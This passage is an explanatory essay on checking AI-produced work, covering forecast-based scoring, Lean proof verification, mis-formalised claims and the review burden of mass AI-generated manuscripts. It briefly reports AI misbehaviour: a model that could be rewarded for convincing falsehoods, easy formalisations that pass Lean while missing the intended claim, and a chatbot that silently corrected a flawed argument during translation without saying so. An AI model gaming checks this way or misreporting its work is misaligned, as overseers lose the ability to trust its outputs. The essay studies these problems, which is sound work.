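Forecasts can also be used to score ideas whose value becomes clear only later. Suppose a forecasting model gives a drug trial a 30% chance of success. A second model points out a flaw in an earlier, unsuccessful trial of the drug, and the forecast rises to 60%. The second model scores log(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69 points if the new trial succeeds and log(0.4 / 0.7) = −0.56 if it fails. Peer prediction uses the same kind of formula, but here the trial's result replaces other models' answers, so models can't earn points by sharing a misconception.

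In this version, the reward still has to wait for the trial. Developers could instead reward the second model as soon as the forecast changes, but the model could then be rewarded for a convincing falsehood until the forecaster had learned from enough completed trials not to believe it. One participant in the discussion, who studies such markets, suspects that a small number of testable claims would keep the whole system accurate, but has not yet tested this.

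Outcomes help least when they are slow, rare or dangerous. Suppose a developer estimates that each new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the real figure is 5%. The chance of releasing 20 systems without a catastrophe is 82% at a 1% risk and 36% at a 5% risk. Even a perfect record would therefore be weak evidence for the lower figure, and clear evidence against it would require a catastrophe.

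Relying on outcomes could also change which research gets done. Another participant worried that AI will speed up work with measurable results, such as making models more capable, more than it speeds up safety research, which often depends on philosophical questions that no experiment can settle.

### What a proof checker settles

Checking a formal mathematical proof requires neither an expert's opinion nor a long wait. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. Mathematicians rarely write proofs in such detail, but software now makes doing so practical.

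The most widely used system is Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013. A person or an AI model writes the definitions, the claim and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a presentation by Lean's creator, notes that several independent kernels exist and that anyone can build another.

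This makes Lean an unusually good source of feedback for training, because it accepts valid formal proofs and rejects invalid ones regardless of whether experts find the proof convincing or expected the claim to be true.

People still have to decide whether the formal claim says what they meant. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A model might formalise it badly in several ways:

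| What the formal version says | Why it is easy to prove |
|---|---|
| Every even number above 2 that is twice a prime is the sum of two primes | The number is that prime plus itself |
| 100 is the sum of two primes | 3 + 97 = 100 |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers | One of them can be 1 |
| Every even number that is above 2 and below 2 is the sum of two primes | No such number exists |

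Lean would correctly accept a proof of any of these, but that proof would not establish the conjecture. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, warns its model that Lean does not catch such mismatches and instructs it to look for them. They include added assumptions and fixed values where the original covers every case.

A written proof can also differ from its formal version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and produced a valid proof. The Lean proof therefore did not confirm the written argument.

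They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of a much longer proof. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. One intermediate result in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. Another bound has a different form in the Lean proof, which reaches it by a different argument.

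Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean establishes the final theorem, but they argue that this doesn't show the written proof is correct. They don't claim it is wrong, but they say a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate result should take it from the Lean version or check it separately. They also prove that no program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result doesn't establish how often translation goes wrong in practice, since most texts are much clearer than the worst cases.

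### More proofs than people can read

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that they contain 372 families of results and came from about 4,000 attempted problems. The claimed results include major advances in several fields.

Experts could not review so many papers in a reasonable time. If one specialist spent a week on each of OpenAI's manuscripts, reviewing them all would take almost 14 years of work. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. A few months earlier, the organisers of a test called First Proof had paid specialists to spend two days grading AI solutions to just ten research problems. Even then, some solutions were so close to the pass mark that the best system's score was "six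 or seven" out of ten.

Lean greatly reduces this work for the results that have formal proofs. OpenAI said it had formalised 300 main results from the 719 manuscripts that remained after three withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026). To check whether one of these results is true, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. The ten results OpenAI had published in August filled 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that each came with a Lean proof that a machine can recheck.

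The results without formal proofs are less certain. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned they might contain errors. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Liu also describes a checking system in which one AI agent suggests possible errors and another tests them. The system found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints that OpenAI's own model had missed. Liu helped build the system, but the case shows that proofs outside Lean still depend on critics and readers.

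People still have to check whether a formal proof answers the intended question. The website Left to Solve invites people to set AI agents to work on more than 45,000 open problems. According to Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Richard DeMillo, reviewers have classified many of the machine-accepted submissions as addressing the wrong question. The post gives no exact figure, and DeMillo is a prominent critic of such projects.

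A longer proof need not leave more work for people. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, has about 17 million lines of Lean and only a short explanatory note. *ProofVMM* (2026), a framework for auditing Lean proofs, cites an audit that examined the statement and reran the proof through the checking process, so nobody has to read all 17 million lines to know that the theorem is true.

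### Whether a proof needs human understanding

DeMillo and Richard Lipton object that a proof has to do more than establish a truth. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that proofs belong to a social process in which mathematicians criticise an argument, absorb it and develop a shared intuition for it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October release in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They compare the large volume of unreadable proofs to industrial pollution and argue that people will run out of attention before they can separate the valuable results from the rest.

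The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a related objection about trust in his essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He describes Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptical colleague who questions every step. He believes results verified in Lean, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

On the narrow question of whether a theorem follows from the axioms, a formal check in Lean is better evidence than agreement among experts, because anyone can run the same proof through a different kernel. A panel of experts has no comparable way to show that its members don't share a misconception and haven't all missed the same mistake.

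The social process may also be least available where people most need assurance. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand, so people need other ways to establish that those programs work. Nesterov adds that people already use programs they don't fully understand. For example, a neural network can beat a chess grandmaster even though nobody can find the chess insight in its numbers.

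People can also come to understand a result after a model produces it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) extracts reusable ideas from the October release and so far covers 38 of the 372 families.

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes 21 solutions that OpenAI proposed to open problems. The mathematicians who had compiled the problems counted only 10 as genuine solutions to the problems as posed. They found the material poorly written and had to put substantial effort into understanding and rewriting it, which supports DeMillo and Lipton's point about attention.

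The objection therefore explains what mathematicians want from a proof better than it casts doubt on the theorem. A developer can reward correct proofs without understanding them, but someone still has to understand the subject well enough to decide which statements are worth proving and whether the formal versions match them.

Outside mathematics, people also have to judge whether a proof's assumptions are true. A proof checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from them, so one in 1880 would have accepted any valid derivation that started from the existence of the aether. A developer who wanted a formal proof that an AI system is safe would have to define "safe" and describe the system and its surroundings in formal terms. If experts shared a mistaken belief about any of these, the system could be dangerous despite a valid proof.
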